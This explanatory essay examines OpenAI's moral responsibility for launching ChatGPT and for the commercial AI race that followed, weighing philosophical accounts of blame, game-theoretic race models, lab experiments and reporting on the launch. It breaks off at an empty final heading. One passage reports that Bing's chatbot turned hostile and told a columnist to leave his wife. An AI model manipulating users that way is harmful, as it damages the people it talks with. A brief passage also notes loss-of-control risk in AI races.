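# Moral responsibility for the ChatGPT launch and the commercial AI race that followed

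## What does it take to be to blame for a race?

On 30 November 2022, the artificial intelligence (AI) company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public. Google and Microsoft hurried to release chatbots of their own, and the whole industry sped up. Critics blame OpenAI for starting a commercial race in a technology that its chief executive thought could end in catastrophe. Defenders answer that the rivals made their own choices, that another company would soon have released something similar, or that the public gained from encountering the technology early. Judging between these views requires facts about the product and the company, a model of how races work, and a few distinctions from moral philosophy.

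### ChatGPT and the company behind it

ChatGPT was a large language model, a program that engineers train on a huge body of human writing to predict which words are likely to come next, and it was further trained for conversation. OpenAI finished training the underlying model, one of its GPT-3.5 series, in early 2022. According to the launch post (OpenAI, 2022), the company then had people write sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained the model on them. Trainers also ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scored answers roughly as a person would, and adjusted the chatbot over several rounds so that its answers scored higher. OpenAI had already used nearly the same process to make an earlier model, InstructGPT, so critics and defenders are judging a release more than an invention. The company called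 ChatGPT a "research preview", made it free and asked users to report faults. It acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded right and sometimes complied with harmful requests.

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its Charter, a public statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars, mostly for computing, and they created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors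 and employees agreed in writing that the duty to the Charter came before their own returns, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where the two might conflict.

Microsoft was the main investor. It put in $1 billion in July 2019 and a further sum in March 2021. The size of that second payment is blacked out in the Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a British merger decision, but the totals there leave $2 billion, which matches the figure that Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reported from company documents. Microsoft's much larger investment of $10 billion came in January 2023, after the launch. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing, and it acknowledged to the Competition and Markets Authority that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019. It had a right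 to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board and never used it. On the day of the launch, then, OpenAI was a firm of about 300 people with a rich and influential partner, and final authority lay with a nonprofit board on which executives, among them the chief executive Sam Altman, sat beside outsiders. (The arrangement has since changed. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a renamed OpenAI Foundation has since October 2025 controlled a public benefit corporation whose shareholders hold ordinary stock, Microsoft roughly 27% of it.)

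### How a race works

An AI race is a competition in which each developer speeds up, and may cut precautions, because it expects the others to. Three researchers at OpenAI analysed this problem more than three years before ChatGPT. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats careful development as a collective-action problem, in which all the firms would do better if they all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by not cooperating. Care takes time and money, so if there is an advantage in coming first, a firm that cuts its testing gets ahead and gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs.

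Their analysis uses letters for the payoffs. The numbers below are invented, with higher ones better and Firm A's payoff first in each pair.

| | Firm B waits | Firm B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A hurries** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm B waits, Firm A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by hurrying. If Firm B hurries, Firm A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by hurrying. Hurrying is better for Firm A in both cases, and the same is true for Firm B. So both hurry and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

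Askell and colleagues list five things that make restraint more likely: more trust between the firms, a bigger shared gain when all hold back, a smaller loss for a firm that waits alone, a smaller gain for a firm that hurries while the other waits, and a bigger shared loss when everyone hurries. Changing the fourth is enough by itself to alter the game. Suppose that hurrying while the other waits is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid untested products. A firm should now wait if it expects its rival to wait (3 against 2), but should still hurry if it expects its rival to hurry (1 against 0). If the rival waits with probability *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* and hurrying is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so waiting is better whenever *p* is above one half.

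The difference between the two games greatly affects blame. With the original numbers, Firm B hurries whatever Firm A does, so Firm A can fairly argue that its haste did not change Firm B's decision. With the smaller prize, seeing Firm A hurry can push Firm B's estimate of *p* below one half and lead it to hurry when it would otherwise have waited. Which game the AI companies were playing in late 2022 depends on what Google and the others were planning before ChatGPT appeared.

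Real firms' choices are more complicated than either table shows. Firms can be careful to varying degrees, they can neglect safety without ever deciding to, and they cannot always see what a rival is doing. They also compete repeatedly, which makes restraint easier because a firm that breaks ranks can expect retaliation later. Coming first may not be an advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Askell and colleagues acknowledge all this and present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. Some such traps are also good for the public. A price war, for example, hurts sellers but helps buyers. A race does harm when haste hurts people outside the firms and nothing penalizes the firms for it. Drug companies also want to be first, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation,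 liability and the market make unsafe products expensive for them.

This arithmetic explains why a firm would hurry, but it is not a moral defence, because a firm can have an excellent commercial reason to do something it should not do.

### Cause, blame and repair

OpenAI is causally responsible for the race if the launch contributed to it, whether or not anyone did wrong. It is blameworthy if it deserves blame for the launch or its results, given what it knew, could have known and could have done. It has a remedial responsibility if it has a duty to help fix a bad situation.

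A person who causes a bad outcome may not be to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect, and who may well be blameless. People can also have to answer for a bad outcome without having been at fault. Adams (2014) argues that this is because it is often right to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to choose. He adds that several parties often share ownership of a risk, which is relevant when a whole industry ran it together.

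Blame requires more than causation. The agent must have had enough control over the act, known enough about it, and been at fault in some way. The knowledge condition is the most difficult. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, his ignorance seems to excuse him. It excuses him much less if he overlooked a warning sign above the button, because then he is to blame for not knowing.

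Philosophers also disagree about how exact John's foresight has to be. Some require him to have believed that Mary might break her arm. Others require only that he believed somebody might get hurt, and many ask only what he could reasonably have foreseen. On the looser standards, it would be enough that OpenAI's leaders could have expected a popular chatbot to make competitors hurry, even if nobody at OpenAI predicted what Google's managers would do that December.

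The philosopher Carolina Sartorio gives a principle for moving from blame for an act to blame for its results: someone who is responsible for an act is also responsible for what it causes, provided that the knowledge condition holds for the result as well. The philosopher Andrew Khoury rejects this move. He thinks that people deserve blame only for the moral quality of what they will, never for how things turn out. If he is right, the people who launched ChatGPT could be to blame for a careless decision but not for the race. Most everyday judgements fit Sartorio's view, as does the ordinary complaint against OpenAI, which is about what the launch led to.

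A defender can answer that complaint with a justification or an excuse. A justification is a reason that makes the act right despite the harm it does. An excuse concedes that the act was wrong but gives a reason to blame the agent less or not at all. A partial excuse is called mitigation. In one of Sliwa's examples from *The Power of Excuses*, a villain threatens at gunpoint to kill a parent's child unless the parent compliments his hideous sweater. The parent lies, and the lie is justified. In another, a witness under police intimidation gives false testimony that sends an innocent person to prison. The testimony is wrong, because the threats were less serious than years in prison, but the pressure may still excuse it.

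Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, notes that it has been hard to agree on exactly what separates excuses from justifications. The philosopher Jay Wallace, for instance, thinks that an excuse works by showing that the agent broke no moral obligation. Sliwa objects that this turns excuses into justifications and leaves nothing to say about the witness. On Sliwa's account, an excuse shows that the wrong did not come from the agent's lack of a decent intention when they acted. The excuse changes how others may respond to the wrongdoer, but some response is still appropriate.

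The distinction between a justification and an excuse matters because defenders of OpenAI can use the same claim as either. "A rival was about to release a chatbot" may mean that launching first was the better thing to do, or that launching was wrong but most companies would have given in to the same pressure. The justification requires evidence that the launch did more good than waiting would have done, while the excuse requires evidence that the pressure was real and motivated the people who decided.

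John, Mary and the witness are individuals, while OpenAI is a company. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* starts from the everyday practice of judging groups as well as individuals by how seriously they take their responsibilities. The case for including companies is that they can meet the conditions for blame through their procedures, which let them gather information, weigh reasons, commit to principles and reverse decisions. OpenAI could do all of that in 2022, and had put in writing which of its aims came first. The objection that a company feels no guilt is a fair point about punishment but a weaker one about whether the company acted badly. Blaming a company also does not clear the people who ran it.

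### Two ferries in fog

Two ferry companies, North Line and South Line, run boats across the same strait. One foggy morning, both captains think it wiser to wait in harbour. The passengers are impatient and will board whichever boat leaves. North Line sails. South Line's captain sees his passengers starting to walk across the quay, casts off to avoid losing them, and runs aground. North Line's boat arrives safely.

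Nobody at North Line steered the boat that hit the rocks, but South Line's captain had been content to wait until North Line left. How much blame North Line deserves depends on several questions, each of which has a counterpart in the launch of ChatGPT.

1. Why did North Line sail when it did? If its captain believed that South Line was about to cast off, does that excuse him?
2. What did the sailing set off? South Line may have followed because of it, or may have been getting ready to leave anyway.
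3. Could North Line have foreseen that South Line would follow?
4. Had North Line promised in public not to race other boats, as some readers think OpenAI did in its Charter?
5. South Line's captain knew about the fog and chose to sail. Does his free choice take blame away from North Line, or does it only add a second party to blame?
6. Suppose a third ferry had its engines running and would have left ten minutes later. Does North Line deserve less blame because someone else would soon have done the same?
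7. North Line might argue that crews and harbours learn to handle fog only by making short trips in it. OpenAI gives a similar reason for releasing its systems in stages. How good a defence is that?
8. Who at North Line is to blame: the captain, the owner who wanted the fares, the crew who cast off the ropes, or directors who heard about it afterwards?
9. Must North Line now send a boat to help, even if it did nothing wrong?
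10. How much blame is left when all of this is weighed, and would there be any less if South Line's boat had happened to miss the rocks?

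## Why did OpenAI release ChatGPT when it did, and does fear of a rival excuse it?

In the autumn of 2022 OpenAI had a working chatbot that it did not expect to release soon, but by the end of November the public was using it. The people involved give different reasons for the change of plan. The reason that matters most for judging blame is a rumour about a competitor.

### How the decision came about

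OpenAI's main project that year was GPT-4, a much stronger model than the GPT-3.5 series behind ChatGPT. The chatbot began as a way to improve such models. According to Kahn, one team wanted to train them by trial and error, using constant feedback from people in conversation. The first testers were lukewarm because they did not know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Kahn that releasing the general chatbot after all was almost a "Hail Mary", or desperate last resort. Forbes similarly reported in early 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025) that Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in the autumn. They changed their minds in November, after the expert versions had failed to catch on inside the company and tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion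 had set off a boom in AI.

These accounts describe a company short of better ideas, but other reporting suggests that OpenAI was in a hurry. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023), a New York Times column that drew on three unnamed people with knowledge of OpenAI, reports that the company had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November 2022, an executive instead told staff to release a free chatbot within two weeks, using an older model, which confused some of them. ChatGPT came out thirteen days later. According to the column, some top executives feared that rivals would upstage OpenAI with their own chatbots before GPT-4 was out, and they also hoped to collect feedback for improving the new model.

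Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) identified the rival as Anthropic, an AI company that Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, founded with several colleagues after leaving in late 2020. Four unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI had considered a March 2023 launch for a chat-based assistant, alongside GPT-4. Then, in mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's own chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One of the four remembered the message as "We got to ship this in two weeks."

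The journalist Karen Hao tells the same story in *Empire of AI* (2025) and adds that Anthropic was not planning an imminent release. Sebastian Mallaby's history of the AI laboratory DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), seems to agree. *Book review*, a LessWrong forum post about Mallaby's book, describes the launch as a hasty response to a false rumour about Anthropic.

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, remembers more deliberation. OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day* summarizes his CNBC interview from a year after the launch. He said the executives spent a whole meeting, weeks before the launch, on whether to release the chatbot. OpenAI had few chips to spare and thought of itself as a supplier of tools to developers and businesses. Altman favoured "just trying it" because he thought there was something important and personal about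 talking to the models in text. The researchers who built ChatGPT have talked mostly about their surprise at its success. Liam Fedus told The Verge (2024) that the model "couldn't even do arithmetic", which helps explain the modest label "research preview" but not the timing of the launch.

The accounts can largely be reconciled. Brockman explains why OpenAI had an unused chatbot, and the rumour explains why the company released it in November instead of the following March. Lightcap's meeting is harder to place. If it came before the rumour, OpenAI was already thinking about a release, but if it came after, the executives were debating whether to go through with one.

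Named executives have a reason to describe the launch as a modest experiment rather than a reaction to alarm, while unnamed sources may have grievances and can't be questioned. Some of Reuters' four sources may also be among Roose's three. Still, two news organizations reported the same two-week order more than three years apart, and Hao's book supports their accounts. This is good evidence for the order and the fear behind it. Altman's personal part in the order and exactly what he had heard are less certain.

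OpenAI declined to comment for Roose's column. It did respond to a different suspicion, that it had timed the launch to help raise money, telling Kahn it was a coincidence that the launch came during a large funding round.

### From the rumour to an excuse

Suppose that the rumour did drive the decision. A defender of OpenAI could then argue as follows.

1. Anthropic was about to release a chatbot.
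2. If OpenAI came second, it would lose influence over how AI develops.
3. OpenAI's influence was good for the world.
4. Releasing ChatGPT early was a necessary and proportionate way to keep that influence.

If all four premises are true, the launch was justified. If some are false but OpenAI's leaders reasonably believed them, the leaders may have an excuse. But the argument is a reconstruction, and Brockman and Lightcap gave other reasons on the record. This is a problem for the defence, because competitive pressure can excuse the executives only if it influenced their decision. OpenAI's defenders therefore weaken their appeal to fear of Anthropic when they rely on the executives' own accounts.

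### An unchecked rumour

The rumour was right that Anthropic had a chatbot. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and held it back, by its own later account to do safety research. But if Hao is right, no release was imminent, and Reuters dates Claude's launch to a few months after ChatGPT's. A threat that did not exist cannot justify OpenAI's launch, so a defender has to excuse it instead, by arguing that OpenAI's leaders made an honest mistake.

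An honest mistake is a weaker excuse when the person should have checked. How much checking a decision requires depends on the stakes and on how hard it is to find out the truth. OpenAI's leaders can fairly say that it was hard to learn what a rival was planning, because companies keep their release plans secret and would not give a competitor a reliable answer. They also knew several of Anthropic's founders well and had good reason to think those founders could build a good chatbot.

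But even without knowing Anthropic's plans, OpenAI could have finished its chatbot, kept it ready, and released it within days of any announcement from Anthropic. Anyone who defends launching at once has to show that it was better than waiting in this way.

Let *q* be the probability that the rumour is true, *L* the loss to the world if OpenAI comes second by a few days, and *H* the harm of starting a race that nobody else was about to start. If the rumour is true, launching at once avoids *L*, and the race would have started anyway. If it is false, launching at once causes *H*. Launching at once is therefore better only if *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*H*. If the rumour is as likely to be true as false, *L* has to be larger than *H*. If it has only a 20% chance of being true, *L* has to be more than four times *H*.

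This is a simplification, and nobody at OpenAI could have given it exact numbers, but it shows that an unreliable rumour can justify a sudden launch only if a few days' delay would have been very harmful. Neither Roose nor Reuters mentions any attempt to check the story or to hold a finished product in reserve. News reports leave things out, so this is weak evidence that nobody tried. If nobody did, the decision was careless even though the fear was sincere.

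### What second place would have cost

Other companies had gained very little from being first with a public chatbot. Meta had released one called BlenderBot some months earlier, and it flopped. Meta also withdrew another system, Galactica, after three days online. Roose reports that these failures made some OpenAI employees doubt that ChatGPT would succeed. OpenAI also had GPT-4 almost ready, so if Anthropic had released Claude in December, OpenAI could have responded within a few months with a far better model than the one it rushed out.

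The staff's forecasts also count against the defence. Willison (2023) quotes a report in The Atlantic that some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. People who expected so small an audience might still have wanted to release first, perhaps to impress researchers or investors, but it is harder to believe they thought OpenAI's influence on the future of AI depended on releasing first.

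Anthropic's experience of coming second supports both sides of the argument over whether fear of a rival excuses the launch. Anthropic spent about three years catching up, according to Reuters, which is a long time in this industry. In late 2025, a new version of its programming tool, Claude Code, put OpenAI on the defensive. That December Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI, and Lightcap told a conference that it would force the company to focus, as Fortune (2025) reported. Coming second therefore set Anthropic back, but Anthropic kept its influence over the industry. Much of the setback came from ChatGPT's enormous popularity, which OpenAI's leaders say they did not expect, so they cannot easily claim that they acted to secure that advantage.

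### Whose influence, and good for whom?

In Hao's account, the executives worried about losing OpenAI's lead and about how that would affect the morale of staff who had worked hard to win it. Neither worry carries much moral weight by itself. OpenAI's interest in its market position gave it a motive to launch, but that is no reason for people outside the company to accept a risk. Employers owe their staff things such as fair pay, honesty and some care not to waste years of their work, but they don't owe them first place in the market, and employees' disappointment matters little compared with dangers to everyone else. OpenAI's own rules put its mission before investors' returns, so under those rules its market position counted only as a means to that mission.

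So the defender has to show that OpenAI's influence did good, compared with Anthropic's in particular. *Gods and Demons* (2025), the chapter of Hao's book on the split between the two companies, describes a fundamental disagreement over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilization. Amodei took it very seriously and found Altman's conduct alarming. An OpenAI executive whose main concern was safety therefore had less to fear from Anthropic than from almost any other competitor. Hao also notes that Anthropic made the most of its careful image, but that image is weak evidence that it was careful. Altman may sincerely have thought that his own company would do better, but the defence requires that OpenAI's lead was in fact better than Anthropic's would have been, and by enough to justify a race. The argument would be easier if the executives had been worried about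 Google or Meta. Roose's sources did mention rival companies in the plural, but the rumour in the later accounts was about Anthropic.

There is also reason to distrust any company that makes this argument about itself. Kahn recounts that OpenAI's founders met in 2015 because Google had bought DeepMind and they feared Google would monopolize AGI. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had hoped the best researchers would work in a single team, and he felt betrayed. Five years later, Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI because they did not trust its leaders. Each group thought the world would be safer if it led AI development, and they cannot all have been right. People adopt this belief easily when they stand to gain from it, so it needs outside support before it can justify imposing risks on others.

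### Whether an early release was necessary and proportionate

Releasing ChatGPT in November was one of several ways for OpenAI to protect its position. It could also have kept a finished chatbot in reserve, offered it first to a limited group of users, or stuck to the plan of launching with GPT-4. A limited trial would have made less of an impression, and a rival might have drawn the attention first during the months spent waiting for GPT-4. But these drawbacks concern OpenAI's publicity, so anyone defending the release has to explain why they would also have been bad for the world.

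The defence is stronger on proportion. ChatGPT used a modest model, and rivals complained that the underlying technology was not very new. If the only harms to consider were wrong answers and schoolchildren using it to write their essays, even a fairly small benefit might have outweighed them.

The complaint against OpenAI is about a different harm, the response of its competitors, which the executives barely mention when they describe their deliberations. Lightcap recalls doubts about whether the release was the right thing to do or worth the company's time, and the specific worries in the summary of his interview are about chips and what sort of company OpenAI was. He may have left things out. But if the executives could have foreseen how competitors would respond, their apparent neglect of it matters for the excuse, because nobody can judge a step proportionate without weighing its largest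 harm.

As a last resort, a defender could say that the pressure was too great. But Sliwa's witness lied under police intimidation, whereas OpenAI faced the possible loss of a lead, with Microsoft's money behind it and its best model nearly finished. Many executives would have given in to that pressure, which may soften the judgement on these ones, but they still had a choice.

### When every firm reasons this way

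In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state arms itself for protection, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in turn, and all of them end up in more danger although none wanted a fight. The same can happen between companies. If OpenAI prepares a chatbot because it has heard that Anthropic is preparing one, Anthropic may soon hear of OpenAI's plans and see them as a threat, even if OpenAI meant them as a precaution.

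In the milder of the two games in the first section, a rumour is enough to make a firm hurry instead of wait. Suppose that five firms all follow the rule "launch if you hear that a rival is about to", and that each has a 10% chance in a given season of hearing a convincing false rumour. If the rumours are independent, the probability that at least one firm launches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The others then have a real launch to react to, so a rule that looks prudent for each firm can let one false rumour set off the whole industry.

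Fear of a rival also makes people accept more danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a future race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. It adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes rumours harder to check.

If the launch came from a security dilemma, OpenAI's leaders are partly excused, because they meant no harm and were reacting to a situation they had not created alone. But people who understand such a trap have more reason to be careful in it, and OpenAI's own researchers had described this one in 2019 and listed trust between developers among the remedies. OpenAI's leaders were unlikely to build that trust by acting on a rumour about a company run by former colleagues.

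Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to wait. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from antitrust law, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The allegation is unproven and concerns a much broader slowdown in 2026, but it supports the view that OpenAI could not safely have agreed with Anthropic to wait. The suit has no bearing on a company that decides to wait on its own, since that requires no agreement.

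Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. *Book review* doubts it, and points out that states more hostile to each other than the United States and China are today have cooperated on nuclear weapons. But their treaties took years of negotiation and inspection, and OpenAI gave itself two weeks to release ChatGPT.

### Racing in the laboratory

Two experiments from 2026 test whether competitive pressure makes players take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, put them in pairs and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Safe earned 1 point if the other player chose Safe and 0.6 if the other chose Unsafe,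 while Unsafe earned 2.4 and 2 points in the same two cases. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, which the players split if they tied.

Choosing Unsafe carried a risk only at the end, when a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no such risk. Under the rules, a player who makes the same choice every time over nine rounds can expect these points.

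| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always Unsafe, 10% maximum risk** | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| **Always Unsafe, 60% maximum risk** | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| **Always Unsafe, 90% maximum risk** | 12.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk of losing the prize was 10%, Unsafe was the better choice whatever the rival did. When it was 60% or 90%, Safe was better against a rival who consistently played Safe, and Unsafe was better against one who played Unsafe. Players could also mix their choices, which made restraint fragile. Against a rival who always played Safe, playing Unsafe in one round out of nine was enough to win the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of losing it even under the 90% maximum.

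Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People in the 90% group did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than people in the 60% group, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players copied each other. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

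The finding in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead went with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first moves. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

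Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the averages of seven models ranged from 17% to 83%. In races with three to five players, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33% of decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the researchers told it to play an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). These choices may not reflect much understanding, since another small model the researchers audited recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the game only 22% of the time. Falling behind has no single effect on language models, and their behaviour is poor evidence about executives in any case.

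The human experiment is more relevant to OpenAI, but it has limits, which the paper largely acknowledges. The main patterns came from analysis done after the fact, and they are associations, not proof of cause. Every player had a rival, so the study cannot show how people would behave without one. The players were individuals in a short game, not executives with colleagues, lawyers and a board, and over half were from South Africa or Poland. They alone bore the risks they took, whereas a careless AI company puts other people in danger.

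Players in the experiment also reacted to moves they had seen, whereas OpenAI reacted to a rumour of a move that Anthropic had not made. The finding about copying therefore fits Google's position after ChatGPT appeared better than it fits OpenAI's before. OpenAI also already had GPT-4, so it was not clearly behind. The experiment does give some reason to think that competition can push people into taking risks even if they are not reckless by nature. That could lessen OpenAI's blame, but it cannot justify the launch, because people ought to resist some temptations even when they are common.

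### The firm that always yields

A more persuasive defense of OpenAI is based on what would happen if a careful company held back every time a rival might be about to release something. Less careful companies would learn that they could displace it by seeming to hurry. They would attract the customers, the researchers and the attention of legislators, and the careful company's warnings would count for less each year. Eventually, the companies that never hold back would control the technology.

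This is a good argument against always yielding, but it does not show that OpenAI was right to refuse in November 2022. The case for refusing is strong when the rival is reckless, the evidence of its plans is solid and the position at stake would be hard to recover. The rival OpenAI feared had a reputation for caution, the only evidence of its plans was a rumour, and OpenAI had a better model on the way.

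The argument also conflates keeping up in research with releasing products, which a company can do separately. According to *Gods and Demons*, Amodei believes companies should develop AI faster while restraining its adoption. That approach has its own dangers, since faster research can also start a race, but it shows that even a company determined to stay at the front need not be the first to release a product.

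A company could also match its rivals, a policy between always yielding and moving first. Fernández Domingos and Han included matching in a computer model of their game, as a strategy that starts with Safe and then copies the other player's last move. This strategy came to dominate when the maximum risk was 90%. At 60%, the winning strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy, and at 10% it was to always choose Unsafe. So a company may well profit from moving first when the danger to itself is small or moderate. If most of the danger falls on outsiders, moving first will be profitable more often than it should be. A safety-minded company that wanted to keep its influence could have finished its chatbot, announced that it would answer any rival's release with its own, and waited for a rival to go first.

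## What did the launch set off?

OpenAI launched first, and more than a million people used ChatGPT within five days. On the eve of the launch, Brockman had expected "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times investigation quoted by the blog New Savanna (2023). Sign-ups overwhelmed the servers, so engineers took computing power from other projects. By the spring, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Less than a week after the launch, Carpenter (2022) was already discussing the threat to Google's main business in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*

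### Google's change of course

Google had been holding back its chatbots. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. It announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today. In August 2022, Google let consumers try a limited version of a later system, LaMDA.

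This restraint was partly conscientious and partly commercial. *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023) reports that Google's staff had sent memos for years proposing a chatbot in search. But a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if the answer was harmful or plagiarized. The company also feared bad publicity. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay within a day, after users provoked it into making racist statements. The technology was also not always impressive. The novelist Robin Sloan, who tried a Google writing assistant before ChatGPT came out, told Fortune (2023) that it kept disappointing him.

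Google's whole agenda changed in the nine days after the launch, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wanted a set of AI products ready immediately. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives who were used to being cautious. Deccan Herald, citing an internal slide presentation, reports that the council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. A manager who attended a meeting with Walker later told her staff that he had called AI the company's priority, asked the executives for their concerns and told them to get in line.

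By 21 December, Google's leaders had declared a "code red", according to *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022). The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, came back that month for several meetings at Pichai's invitation and approved plans to add more chatbot features to search. Slides listed more than 20 products for 2023. Google created a fast track for approving AI projects, the "Green Lane", which The Decoder also describes. According to Quartz, Google gave its AI staff 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Victor, in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*, reports that managers told these staff to work at "Bard speed", after the name of the new chatbot.

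The evidence that ChatGPT caused this is about as good as evidence of a company's motives gets. Reporters had slides, recordings and interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers across the industry, and Google changed suddenly after owning similar technology for years. The long list of products is weaker evidence, because it included image and video tools and a third version of an app that Google had opened to the public in August, so some of that work had probably started before the launch. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, a Google spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had mainly encouraged more internal testing.

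Google's conduct fits the milder of the two games in the first section, because it hurried only after a rival had. But ChatGPT also showed how many people wanted a chatbot, which made the reward for moving early look bigger. Timnit Gebru, who once helped lead Google's ethical AI team, favours the explanation based on demand. She thinks Google had been slow because it had no business reason to risk its reputation, and that ChatGPT may have given it one. If she is right, Google's caution would have lasted only until someone proved that the demand existed.

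### Bard, Bing and the telescope

Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023. It ran on LaMDA and went first to a group of "trusted testers", with a public release to follow within weeks (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). In Google's promotional video, Bard wrongly stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Reuters spotted the mistake. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken the first ones in 2004 (Fortune, 2023). On 8 February, the day of a disappointing Bard event in Paris, Google's parent company Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value, and its shares fell by as much as 9% (Coulter and Bensinger, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*).

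The fall in Google's share price was a loss to shareholders, and it is a poor measure of harm to anyone else. It gave Google a reason to be more careful, because investors had punished a faulty product. But the fall also reflected worry that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, which gave the company a reason to hurry even more. Many employees thought it had hurried too much already. One internal meme called the Bard launch and the company's recent layoffs "rushed, botched, and myopic", according to Android Authority's *Google employees are apparently very unhappy with Bard and Sundar Pichai* (2023).

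Microsoft had unveiled its new Bing search engine, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology, on 7 February, between Google's announcement and the Paris event. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that "a race starts today" (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). He also told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google (Wikipedia, *Google Gemini*). Within days, early users found that long conversations could turn the chatbot hostile or strange. It told Roose, the New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five questions. On 21 March, Google opened Bard to some of the public and called it an experiment.

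### Warnings before release

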